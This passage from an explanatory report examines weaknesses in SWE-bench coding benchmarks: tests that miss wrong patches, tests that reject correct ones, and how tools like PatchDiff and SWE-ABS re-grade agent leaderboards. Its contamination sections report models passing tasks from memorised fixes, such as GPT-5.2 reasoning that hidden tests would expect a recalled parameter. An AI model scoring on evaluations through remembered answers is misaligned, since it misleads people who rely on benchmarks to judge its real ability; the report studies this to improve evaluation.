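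One of these concerns Matplotlib, which crashed when saving a figure by *pickling*, Python's way of storing an object to load later. The crash happened because the figure contained a reference to its canvas, which Python could not save. CodeStory's patch drops the reference on saving and leaves it empty after loading. The gold patch looks up the canvas whenever the program needs it, so the canvas is still available after loading. The issue specifies only that saving should not crash. CodeStory's patch achieves that and arguably breaks nothing, since Python could not save figures like this before. But a user who needs the canvas after loading the figure would disagree.

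Running PatchDiff's tests on the original code as well might settle some of the other 50. If the original code and the gold patch give the same result on an input and the agent's patch gives a different one, the agent has changed something that the developers kept, as happened with (*i*, 1). If only the gold patch differs, someone still has to decide whether the issue called for that change. This would not help in the Matplotlib case, because the original code crashed before it had any behaviour to compare.

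### Where the 11% comes from

To estimate the false-pass share among all 877 patches, Wang and colleagues combined the developers' tests with PatchDiff's. The patches divide as follows:

| | Fail another developer test | Pass all developer tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff found a difference | 45 | 215 | 260 |
| PatchDiff found no difference | 23 | 594 | 617 |
| Total | 68 | 809 | 877 |

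The researchers assumed that 28.6% of the 260 patches in the top row are wrong, the same rate as in their sample, which gives about 74. They added the 23 patches that PatchDiff had missed but that failed a developer test, and counted the other 594 as correct. That makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or just over 11%; the paper's figure is 11.0%.

Wrong patches inflate the agents' solve rates by 6.4 percentage points according to the paper's introduction and results, but by 6.2 according to its abstract and the one Wang and colleagues supplied for the ICSE programme. The counts support 6.4. The three agents solved 58.5% of the tasks on average, and 11.0% of those solutions were wrong, which gives 6.4 points. (Dividing 97 wrong patches by 1,500 attempts gives 6.5 because of rounding.) An inflation of 6.2 points would mean 93 wrong patches, not 97. The 6.2 figure is most likely left over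 from an earlier draft.

The estimate can be improved slightly without new data. Patches that fail a developer test make up 17% of the 260 but only 14% of the sample, so the sample underrepresents patches already known to be wrong. It is better to count all 68 of those directly and extrapolate only for the 215 that pass the developers' tests. Of the 66 such patches in the sample, 11 were certainly wrong, which suggests that about 36 of the 215 are. Adding these to the 68 raises the total to 104, or 11.8%.

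### How far the estimate could move

Some of the uncertainty comes from the sample size. The team calculates a margin of error of 9.4 points either way for the 28.6%, which puts the false-pass share at roughly 8% to 14%. The true margin is probably wider, because the three agents attempted the same 500 tasks and may have made the same mistake on some of them. But the bottom of the range is too low, because the 68 patches that fail developer tests and the 11 others that the team found by hand make up 9.0% of the total before any extrapolation.

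Assuming that the 594 unflagged patches are all correct lowers the estimate. PatchDiff found a difference for only 45 of the 68 patches that fail a developer test, so it missed a third of these known errors. If it also missed a third of the errors that no developer test reveals, there are about 18 more wrong patches among the 594, and the false-pass share is nearly 14%. This is a rough guess, since the errors that developers' tests catch may be easier or harder for PatchDiff to find than the rest.

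A better model than GPT-4o mini would presumably find more differences, but not all of them would be errors. *DeepDiff* (2026), which compares the behaviour of security patches, reports that generating more inputs exposes more wrong patches but also wrongly flags more correct ones. The 29.6% therefore depends partly on how thoroughly PatchDiff searched, and a higher figure from a stronger tool would not by itself mean that more patches were wrong.

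The 51 undecided patches affect the estimate far more than any of this. The 11% figure includes only certain errors, so it treats all 51 as correct. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, recommends calculating the result for every possible assignment of the unknown labels. If all 51 were wrong, 73 of the 77 sampled patches would be wrong, and the same extrapolation would put the false-pass share at 31%. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme. Yu and colleagues later obtained 19.78% in *SWE-ABS*, which is between the two, though for newer agents.

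More testing could only raise the lower end of this range because, as Nafis points out, a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. To lower the upper end, a reviewer would need grounds for accepting a patch, and when the issue is vague, those grounds may have to come from the project's maintainers.

The undecided patches could also, in principle, change the ranking of the three agents. After the patches that fail developer tests are removed, CodeStory leads OpenHands by 57.0% to 49.2%. PatchDiff found differences in 74 of CodeStory's remaining patches and 60 of OpenHands's. If all 74 were wrong and all 60 correct, OpenHands would lead by 49.2% to 42.2%. That result is very unlikely, and CodeStory stays ahead whether all the differing patches are counted as correct or all as wrong. But Nafis warns against relying on those two calculations alone, because they leave out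 cases where one agent's unknown patches are mostly correct and the other's are mostly wrong.

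## SWE-ABS: writing tests that target plausible wrong fixes

PatchDiff needs an agent's patch to write a test, so it has to be run again for every new patch. SWE-ABS (Yu et al., ICML 2026) instead uses a language model to add tests to each benchmark task once, so that anyone can grade later agents with the same stronger tests. Because the model doesn't see any agent's work, it has to invent plausible mistakes and then write tests that catch them.

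### Two ways for tests to miss a mistake

Yu and colleagues look for two weaknesses in tests. The first is a *coverage gap*, where no test runs some of the code that a patch affects. For example, if a function handles missing values in a separate branch and every test uses complete data, the tests won't catch a mistake in that branch. The second is a *semantic blind spot*, where the tests run the faulty code but don't check its result, or check it only on inputs for which the faulty code gives the right result.

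A tool that records which lines run during a test can reveal coverage gaps. It doesn't reveal blind spots because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a test can run a changed line without checking what the line does. SWE-ABS therefore has a separate stage for each weakness. Both stages use GPT-5 by default, at an average cost of $2.50 per task.

### Stage one: reaching the code around the fix

The first stage has four steps:

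1. The model reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes new tests that cover unusual inputs. All of them must pass on the gold patch.
2. It reviews its own tests for anything tied to the gold patch, such as the exact text of an error message or an order of results that the issue never asks for, and loosens those tests.
3. A program finds the lines of code connected to the gold patch's changes.
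4. A coverage tool lists which of those lines the new tests fail to run, and the model adds tests that run them.

Step 3 uses *program slicing*, which picks out the lines that can affect a chosen line or be affected by it. Suppose the chosen line computes a price from a quantity. The slice would include the line that reads in the quantity, a condition that decides whether to compute the price, and the line that prints the price. It would leave out a line that formats the date. SWE-ABS starts from the lines the gold patch changed and follows these connections for up to five steps in each direction. It stays inside the function or class that contains the change, which keeps the slice small. But if the patch alters a helper function, the slice misses the effects on callers in other parts of the project.

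An issue in astropy, an astronomy library, was about a misleading error message for a table that lacks a required column. One of the model's first tests required the exact wording of the whole message. After the loosening in step 2, the test checks only that the message contains "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of the two columns involved. A message that said only that a required column was missing would still fail.

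Step 1 treats the gold patch as correct. If a new test fails on the gold patch, the model is prompted to change the test's input or expected output until it passes. This usually corrects a mistake by the model, but it can also turn a mistake by the developers into a requirement. For example, the SymPy fix prints an empty tuple as `(,)`, so any test of the empty tuple that passes on this gold patch has to accept invalid Python.

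### Stage two: inventing wrong fixes

The second stage adapts *mutation testing*, a method from the 1970s for measuring how good a set of tests is. A tool introduces a small error into a program, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, they have missed the error, and the altered program, or *mutant*, is said to have survived.

Mechanical edits like these rarely resemble the mistakes of a programmer who has half understood a problem. SWE-ABS instead asks the model for a subtly wrong patch that addresses the issue and passes the developers' tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026), a separate project on the same benchmark, suggests how much this helps. Its mechanical edits produced surviving mutants on 50 of the 500 Verified tasks, while a language model produced them on 380. Together they covered 77% of the tasks, though this is again a share of tasks,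 not of an agent's passing patches.

One of the SWE-ABS mutants concerns astropy's reader for QDP, a data format in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. The task was to make the reader case-insensitive. The gold patch converts each word to uppercase before comparing it with "NO". The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The existing tests use only the first two spellings, so the mutant passes them.

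SWE-ABS then takes a majority vote of three language-model judgements on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the gold patch. Yu and colleagues checked the equivalence votes by labelling 100 mutants by hand, and the votes matched their labels on 98. SWE-ABS drops the irrelevant mutants and runs the stage-one tests on the rest. If a wrong mutant passes, the model writes a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the tests that rejected it.

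The final suite is

(C − F) ∪ F′ ∪ M

where C is the set of tests from stage one, F contains those that rejected an equivalent mutant, F′ contains the loosened versions of the tests in F, and M contains the tests written against wrong mutants that had passed. In words, SWE-ABS takes the stage-one tests, swaps the overly strict ones for looser versions, and adds the tests aimed at wrong fixes.

The loosening protects correct patches less than the formula suggests. The prompt forbids the model to write a correct patch, so equivalent mutants appear only by accident and tend to be near copies of the gold patch. In one Matplotlib task, the model explained how its mutant would mishandle grid lines, but it had changed only a comment. Exposing an overly specific test requires a correct patch that solves the problem differently, and a copy like this one passes every test the gold patch passes.

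The voters also judge whether a patch is equivalent to the gold patch, which is a stricter standard than correctness. If a correct patch differs from the gold patch on a point that the issue leaves open, the voters would be right to call it non-equivalent, and the model would write a test to reject it. The prompt guards against one version of this by telling the voters to treat a mutant as irrelevant if it only changes a parameter whose value the issue doesn't specify.

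### A database password that is not text

Yu and colleagues introduce their method with the task django-10973. Django can open `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program, and has to give it the database password. The old code wrote the password to a temporary file. Bowring's *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend* suggested simplifying this by using a newer Python function, `subprocess.run`, to pass the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts.

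Django's developers made the change in *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*. Their code stores `str(passwd)`, which converts the password to text if it isn't text already. Their tests replace `subprocess.run` with a stand-in and check that the variable holds the right password. Every password in those tests is already text, so the conversion doesn't affect the result.

Twenty-five of the agents' passing patches store the password without converting it to text with `str()`. SWE-ABS adds a test in which the password is the number 123456, and all 25 fail. In real use, `subprocess.run` would raise an error on such a password because environment variables have to be text. The original tests run the line and check its result, but never try an input on which the conversion matters. Yu and colleagues rightly call this a blind spot in their paper, but wrongly present it as a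 coverage gap in their conference slides.

The 25 patches are probably not wrong. Bowring's request does not mention passwords that aren't text. Django's code before the fix called `replace`, a text-only method, on the password, so a numeric password would have crashed it too. The same code converted the port number with `str(port)`, which suggests that the developers expected numeric ports but not numeric passwords. The 25 patches therefore do what Bowring requested and break nothing that used to work. The gold patch is more robust, and a reviewer might well prefer it, but the 25 rejections over a numeric password look like false fails.

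### What happened to the leaderboard

Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on the patches of the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified as of December 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed (19.78%). On 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), they rejected at least one such patch. The agents' solve rates fell by 14.56 percentage points on average.

| Agent | Solve rate before | Solve rate after | Share of passing patches rejected | Rank |
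|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21.1% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 15.5% | 2 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 20.3% | 3 → 8 |
| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 22.9% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent + Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 14.4% | 8 → 2 |
| Bloop | 71.2% | 59.6% | 16.3% | 25 → 14 |

All 30 agents changed rank. The slides describe Bloop's patches as the most robust because Bloop climbed 11 places, but Sonar's agent lost a smaller share of its passes and climbed less because it started closer to the top.

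As with UTBoost, much of the reshuffling happened because the agents' scores were close. Only 8.4 points separated the first agent from the thirtieth, and the strengthened tests lowered each score by 10.6 to 18.4 points. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 language models from the benchmark's "bash-only" leaderboard, where original solve rates ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%, and no model moved more than three places. Stronger tests therefore made very little difference to telling strong models from weak ones, though they mattered a good deal for ranking agents with similar scores.

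The bash-only results also bear on whether better agents' wrong patches are harder to catch. The new tests rejected 12 of the 40 passing patches from Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the 29, and 82 of the 372 from Claude 4.5 Opus, the strongest. If the strengthened tests are right about every patch, the false-pass share fell only from 30% for Llama to 22% for Claude, while the false-pass rate, the fraction of wrong patches that the original tests missed, rose from 2.5% (12 of 472) to 39% (82 of 210). Overly specific tests could explain some of this pattern, though, since a model that solves more tasks will run into more of them.

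### Which tests did the work

Yu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with parts of the method left out.

| Tests added | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| First batch only | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests against mutants as well | 251 | 14.56 points |

Running more of the code helped little, which supports the view that blind spots are the larger problem. Mutants added 53 tasks and 3.26 points, according to this table and the slides. (The paper's text gives 44 tasks and 3.21 points, probably from an earlier draft.) But the first batch accounts for about 70% of the total drop, so most of the effect came from showing a capable model the issue and the gold patch and asking it for thorough tests.

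The size of the drop also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 random tasks, GPT-5 and the open model GLM-4.7 each strengthened the tests for 31, but the average drop was 19.40 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.93 with GLM-4.7's. Some patches evidently pass one model's tests and fail the other's.

### A hundred rejected patches

Two of the paper's authors sorted 100 rejected patches by cause to see what kinds of mistakes the new tests catch. The paper and the slides give different counts.

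| Type of error | Paper | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 47 | 46 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | 29 |
| Wrong data type | 7 | 13 |
| Edge case or off-by-one error | 7 | 12 |
| Other | 4 | – |

The slides also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 between the two people who sorted the patches. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement, so the two often disagreed about a patch's category.

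Several of the examples are convincing. SymPy's `Permutation` class did not support subclasses properly because some of its internal methods always created a plain `Permutation`. Bloop's agent fixed only a few of these methods, so some operations on a subclass still returned a plain `Permutation`. In Sphinx, a documentation tool, a patch from Sonar's agent printed the expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

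Neither version of the table has a category for correct patches that a test rejected, so the table can't show how many of the 100 rejections were justified. The sorters asked what was wrong with each patch, and they gave the Django password as their example of a wrong data type.

All 100 patches had already passed the developers' tests, which would have removed most patches with obvious faults. These patches therefore don't support the conclusion that language models have largely mastered surface-level correctness and now fail mainly at understanding what code should do.

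### The same method on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark with larger changes in several programming languages. Its best agent at the time solved 45.89% of the tasks. Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of its 731 tasks and regraded the patches of 13 agents. The new tests strengthened 97 tasks (64.7%) and lowered solve rates on this sample by 16.46 points on average. They strengthened 49 of 65 Python tasks, the highest rate of any language, and 2 of 11 TypeScript tasks, the lowest.

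The researchers conclude that a benchmark can be hard for agents and still have weak tests. The results support this, but not the claim on the slides that SWE-ABS strengthens Pro at a higher rate than Verified. A task that no agent has passed can never count as strengthened, and the researchers drew the 150 Pro tasks only from those that at least one agent had passed, whereas the Verified figure covers all 500 tasks. This selection also raises the agents' solve rates on the Pro sample, which leaves more room for a drop. The 16.46 points should therefore not be subtracted from the 45.89%, which covers the whole benchmark.

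### How many of the rejected patches were correct?

The most serious objection to the 19.78% is that an added test, like a developers' test, may reject a correct patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 Verified tasks by hand and found 53 tasks with tests that required a patch to match some detail of the gold patch.

One was a task from pytest, a tool for running tests, which crashed when it tried to display a parameter made of raw bytes. The developers fixed this with a function that makes a safe, shortened description of any value, and they set the maximum length to 42 characters instead of the default 240. The issue doesn't mention a length, but the model wrote a test that fails if the description is longer than 42 characters.

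Yu and colleagues did not remove these 53 tasks from their headline results. They rewrote or deleted the offending tests and kept the tasks in. They also report what happens without them:

| | Tasks strengthened | Patches rejected | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, after the corrections | 251 | 2,184 | 14.56 points |
| Without the 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.22 points |
| Contributed by the 53 tasks | 45 | 501 | 3.34 points |

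Even after the corrections, the new tests rejected 9.5 patches per task on these 53 tasks, compared with 3.8 on the other 447, so about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of all the rejections. These tasks may be unusually easy to get subtly wrong. The corrections may also have been incomplete, so that some of the tests still require details that aren't in the issue.

If all 501 rejections were mistaken, the share of passing patches rejected would fall from 19.78% to 15.2%. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely, which also removes their passing patches from the total, would put the share between 16% and 18%. The exact figure depends on how many of the 11,041 patches belong to those tasks, which can be at most 30 per task. Most of the reported rate therefore doesn't depend on the 53 tasks.

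Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. As Wu and colleagues note, this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The figure is also accurate only if the inspection found every overly specific test, and it missed the numeric password. The paper describes no similar inspection for SWE-bench Pro, so the results there may include more false fails.

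In an outside check, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *TestJack*) ran SWE-ABS on three other coding benchmarks, where it rejected 248 of 2,931 passing attempts. They compared these results with their own audit of the same attempts. In that audit, one AI agent looks for requirements in the task description that a patch may violate and writes tests for them, which the reference solution must pass. A second agent then discards any test that demands something the description doesn't require. The audit confirmed only 50.4% of the SWE-ABS rejections.

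The other half are not necessarily all false fails, because the audit can miss real errors. Yao and colleagues also appear to have used the generated tests without the manual corrections made for Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, their audit rejected 61 of 805 passing patches by GPT-5.6 Sol, or 7.6%, while SWE-ABS rejected at least 14.4% of the passing patches from each of its 30 agents. GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model and may make fewer mistakes, but an audit that judges patches against the task description would also be expected to reject fewer of them. If only half of the 2,184 rejections on Verified were justified, the share of passing patches shown to be wrong would be about 10%.

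Older work on program repair gives a more favourable picture. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 638 patches for Java bugs, in which generated tests compared each patch's behaviour with that of a reference fix. The tests rejected 16 of the 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On closer inspection, ten of the 16 were wrong and only six were false alarms. The tests also rejected 274 patches already labelled wrong, so false alarms made up about 2% of all rejections. However, those bugs came from a different benchmark, and vague GitHub issues leave more room for correct patches to differ.

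Tests written by current models can be much harsher. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on more than 82,000 patches. The agent whose tests rejected the most wrong patches, 88.57% on average, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. "Correct" here means passing the official tests, so some of the rejected patches may have been wrong. The agent's tests also failed to distinguish the original code from the reference fix on about 40% of the tasks, whereas SWE-ABS keeps only tests that the reference fix passes. SWE-ABS therefore probably has a much lower share of false fails, but a high rejection count alone can't establish that.

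The 19.78% may be too low in another respect. SWE-ABS generates at most two mutants per task and looks for uncovered lines only near the patch, so some wrong patches surely pass the strengthened tests. Nobody has measured whether these missed errors outnumber the unjustified rejections. To find out, reviewers would need to judge a random sample of both rejected and accepted patches against the issue, with the option of calling a patch correct.

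## OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct patches, and models that remember the fix

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) started from tasks that the company's own model kept failing, rather than from patches that had passed, as UTBoost, PatchDiff and SWE-ABS did. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

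The audit covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly specific tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests of behaviour the task never mentions | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
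| Other material faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| No material fault found | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |

The first three rows add up to 82 tasks, or 59.4% of the sample. All 82 had passed the 2024 screening. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers, Olivia Watkins said she believed the new reviewers could also see the models' attempted solutions. That would help explain why they found problems the earlier screening had missed. A reviewer who has a sensible patch that failed only needs to find out why it failed, rather than imagine other ways of fixing the bug.

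### A function name nobody mentioned, and two missing issues

The task pylint-4551 has an overly specific test. Pylint checks Python code, and its component pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable `a` declared as text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

The developers' fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by that name, which appears nowhere in the issue. If an agent gives its function a different name, Python stops with an error while loading the test file, and none of the tests in that file run, even if the agent's diagrams are exactly what the user asked for. Neither Jimenez and colleagues' filter for such names nor the 2024 screening removed the task.

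The tests for sympy-18199 check behavior that the task description doesn't mention. The description covers only one bug in `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that finds whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

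However, the developers' pull request fixed three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the two issues they had not been shown, which makes those results false fails.

### From 138 tasks to 500

Two sources overstate the 59.4% figure. Latent Space rounded it up and said that more than 60% of the remaining problems were "unsolvable", although OpenAI had called them "extremely difficult or impossible". *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting memorised solutions, describes it as the share of o3's failures caused by flawed tests. But OpenAI counted tasks, and o3 may well have written a wrong patch for a task whose tests would also have rejected a correct one.

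The percentage also doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently and nobody reviewed. Unfair tests cause failures, so a sample of tasks that o3 did not solve consistently will contain an unusually large share of them. The audit gives almost no information about false passes, because tests that check too little make a task easier to pass, and many tasks with such tests will be among the 362.

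If the audit's reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) have material faults. There may be more, because a task that o3 solves every time can still have an overly specific test. For instance, o3 may always happen to choose the function name that the test imports.

This is well above earlier estimates. Epoch AI had put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, and according to Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators expected scores to level off between 87% and 95%. If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, about 14 tasks below that limit.

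Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the 500 tasks, averaged over five runs, which is far above this supposed limit. That is about 30 failures per run. Even if all of those failures were on the 82 faulty tasks, the model must have passed at least 51 faulty tasks in an average run.

Some of those tasks were probably just very hard. A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by guessing what it requires. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that reads type annotations, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of it. A model can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer.

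### Passing a test by remembering the fix

*Contamination* means that a benchmark's tasks or their solutions are in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the tasks come from popular public repositories, which AI companies use for training.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was given might date from just before then. It chose to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's release notes do list `edit_only` as new in version 4.1.

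Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2's patch for this task is wrong, so it isn't a false pass. But the pass is misleading evidence about the model, because it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could have worked out the required interface from the issue. That matters to anyone choosing an agent for a private codebase, because the model won't have read release notes for that code.

Aleithan and colleagues counted solutions that leak through issue text, which every agent receives, but memory varies from model to model. In the formula for the solve rate, memory can raise *c*, the share of tasks with a correct patch. It can also lower *b*, the fraction of correct patches that the tests reject, because a model that remembers the developers' choices can satisfy tests that require them. If two models were equally skilled but one remembered the required details for half of the 82 faulty tasks, that model could score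 8.2 points higher. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score improved over the previous six months.

Memory may not explain all 31. The written reasoning is good evidence of memory on django-14725, but on other tasks the model may have made a lucky guess or followed a naming convention in the surrounding code.

### Questioning models about the benchmark

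To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the response contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much, and OpenAI staff read the examples it published.

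All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples differ in what they prove. In the clearest example, Gemini was given only a task's identifier. It described a bug in Django's username check and wrote out the corrected pattern, which matches the gold patch.

Given a short description of an issue in astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word the block of code that the gold patch deletes, including its comment. That block was in astropy before the fix, so Opus could have learned it from any earlier copy of the project. An agent working on the task would see the block anyway.

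GPT-5.2's answer contains a significant mistake, although OpenAI describes it as the exact gold patch. The task was to stop Django from querying its database when a login attempt has no username. The gold patch returns early if the username or password is missing, and GPT-5.2 reproduced this condition exactly. But the gold patch first checks whether the login supplied another identifier, such as an email address, to use as the username. GPT-5.2 labeled its version approximate and put the condition before that check, so its patch would refuse a login that supplies an email address instead of a username. A model can therefore remember part of a fix and still need to understand the code to get the rest right.

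OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and looked for details it had not been given. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but this includes naming the right file or function, which a model familiar with Django might work out from the description. The models recalled lines of the patch or test details on more than 18% of the tasks.

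### How much memory adds to the scores

A model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out, so the share of tasks it remembers doesn't show how far its score would fall without memory. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this by consistently renaming files, functions and classes, reordering definitions, and rewriting some of the code without changing what it did. Solve rates on the full benchmark fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models. A fourth model's rate fell by 14.4 points, but that was on 300 tasks chosen for having the strongest signs of leakage.

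Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, so the drop probably reflects general familiarity with these projects as well as memory of specific fixes. A human Django expert would also be slower if every class had a new name. To check that the disguise didn't simply make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation, but only weakly, because the numbers are small. The same model lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, and a proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, which could be missed by chance.

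Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, instead removed the tasks that a model had probably seen. They first tested whether the model could complete distinctive snippets from a repository, as a sign that it had trained on it. They then checked whether the repository's code contained the fix at the model's training cutoff. For TRAE, the top submission in their comparison, removing these tasks left 174 of the 500, and its solve rate fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

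Even this modest drop is mostly because the remaining tasks are harder. By the benchmark's estimates, about 14% of them would take an engineer between one and four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. Weighting each difficulty level by its share of the full benchmark puts TRAE's solve rate on the remaining tasks at 77.6%, 1.2 points below its original score. GPT-4's best submission fell much further, from 22.4% to 12.9%. Newer models seem to depend less on having seen a fix, probably because they can work out more fixes on their own.

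Memory may therefore add only a few points to a strong model's score. But those points could still determine how the top models rank, especially if they come from tasks with unfair tests, which skill alone is often not enough to pass.

Anthropic looked for memorisation in Claude Mythos Preview by having another Claude model compare its patches with the gold patches, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer's patch would have. At the threshold Anthropic used for reference, removing the suspicious tasks shrank each of three SWE-bench benchmarks by 8–15% and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that the results were consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks.

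This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is the stronger model, but the method could easily miss a case like django-14725. A patch that takes one parameter name from memory and is otherwise original may not look much like the gold patch, yet that name can decide whether it passes. In one case that Anthropic caught, the model built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the developers' version and submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions.

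### OpenAI drops the benchmark

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested using SWE-Bench Pro instead. When OpenAI questioned models about that benchmark, it found less contamination, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. Mia Glaese, who had worked on the original Verified set, told Latent Space that the set was valuable when models scored around 20%, but that at current scores it was starting to measure how well an agent guesses the name of a function.

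Bing Liu of Scale AI, a co-author of SWE-Bench Pro, told Paul Sawers that he agreed with the criticisms (*OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, 2026). Scale AI stood to gain from the switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but Liu's team had designed it with these problems in mind before OpenAI published its audit.

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, replied on the discussion site Hacker News after Anthropic's result. Press accepted that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, meaning scores had little room left to rise, but argued that any model below that level could still improve. Other readers objected that OpenAI's complaint was about unfair tests and memorised fixes, not saturation. If a model reaches 93.9% partly by remembering what the tests require, a model that remembers less could score lower even if it is just as good at programming.

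Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still runs it, and it re-evaluated key models with an upgraded agent program the same month OpenAI stopped.

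## SWE-Bench Pro: two audits, a repaired version and a rival with purpose-written tests

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, comes from Scale AI, which also sells evaluation services to AI developers. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and published 731 of them. They wanted longer tasks, and the gold patches average 107 changed lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only one or two lines. To make the fixes harder to memorise, they chose public repositories with licences that discourage commercial use in training, and bought private code from startups for some of the unpublished tasks.

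### Telling the agent what the tests expect

Longer changes make overly specific tests more likely. A new feature usually needs new functions, and the tests have to call them by name. Deng and colleagues dealt with this by adding to the task text. Each task has a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue and a list of requirements, which people wrote with reference to the tests. Where necessary, an interface section lists the classes and functions that the tests call. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the requirements include a function named `stage_from_google_books`. If a test checks for an exact log message, the requirements include its wording.

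Without the added requirements and interface, GPT-5's solve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false fails, which is probably right for most of it. But the requirements also give the agent part of the design, so some of the extra failures may have been patches that were wrong by any standard. The additions don't help with false passes, because they bring the agent's patch closer to what the tests check without making the tests check more.

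OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that frontier models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The lower score matches GPT-5's at medium effort, with limits of 50 turns and two dollars per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results, so a good part of the 57-point rise probably came from looser limits.

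### Datacurve's audit: what the 8.5% and 24% measure

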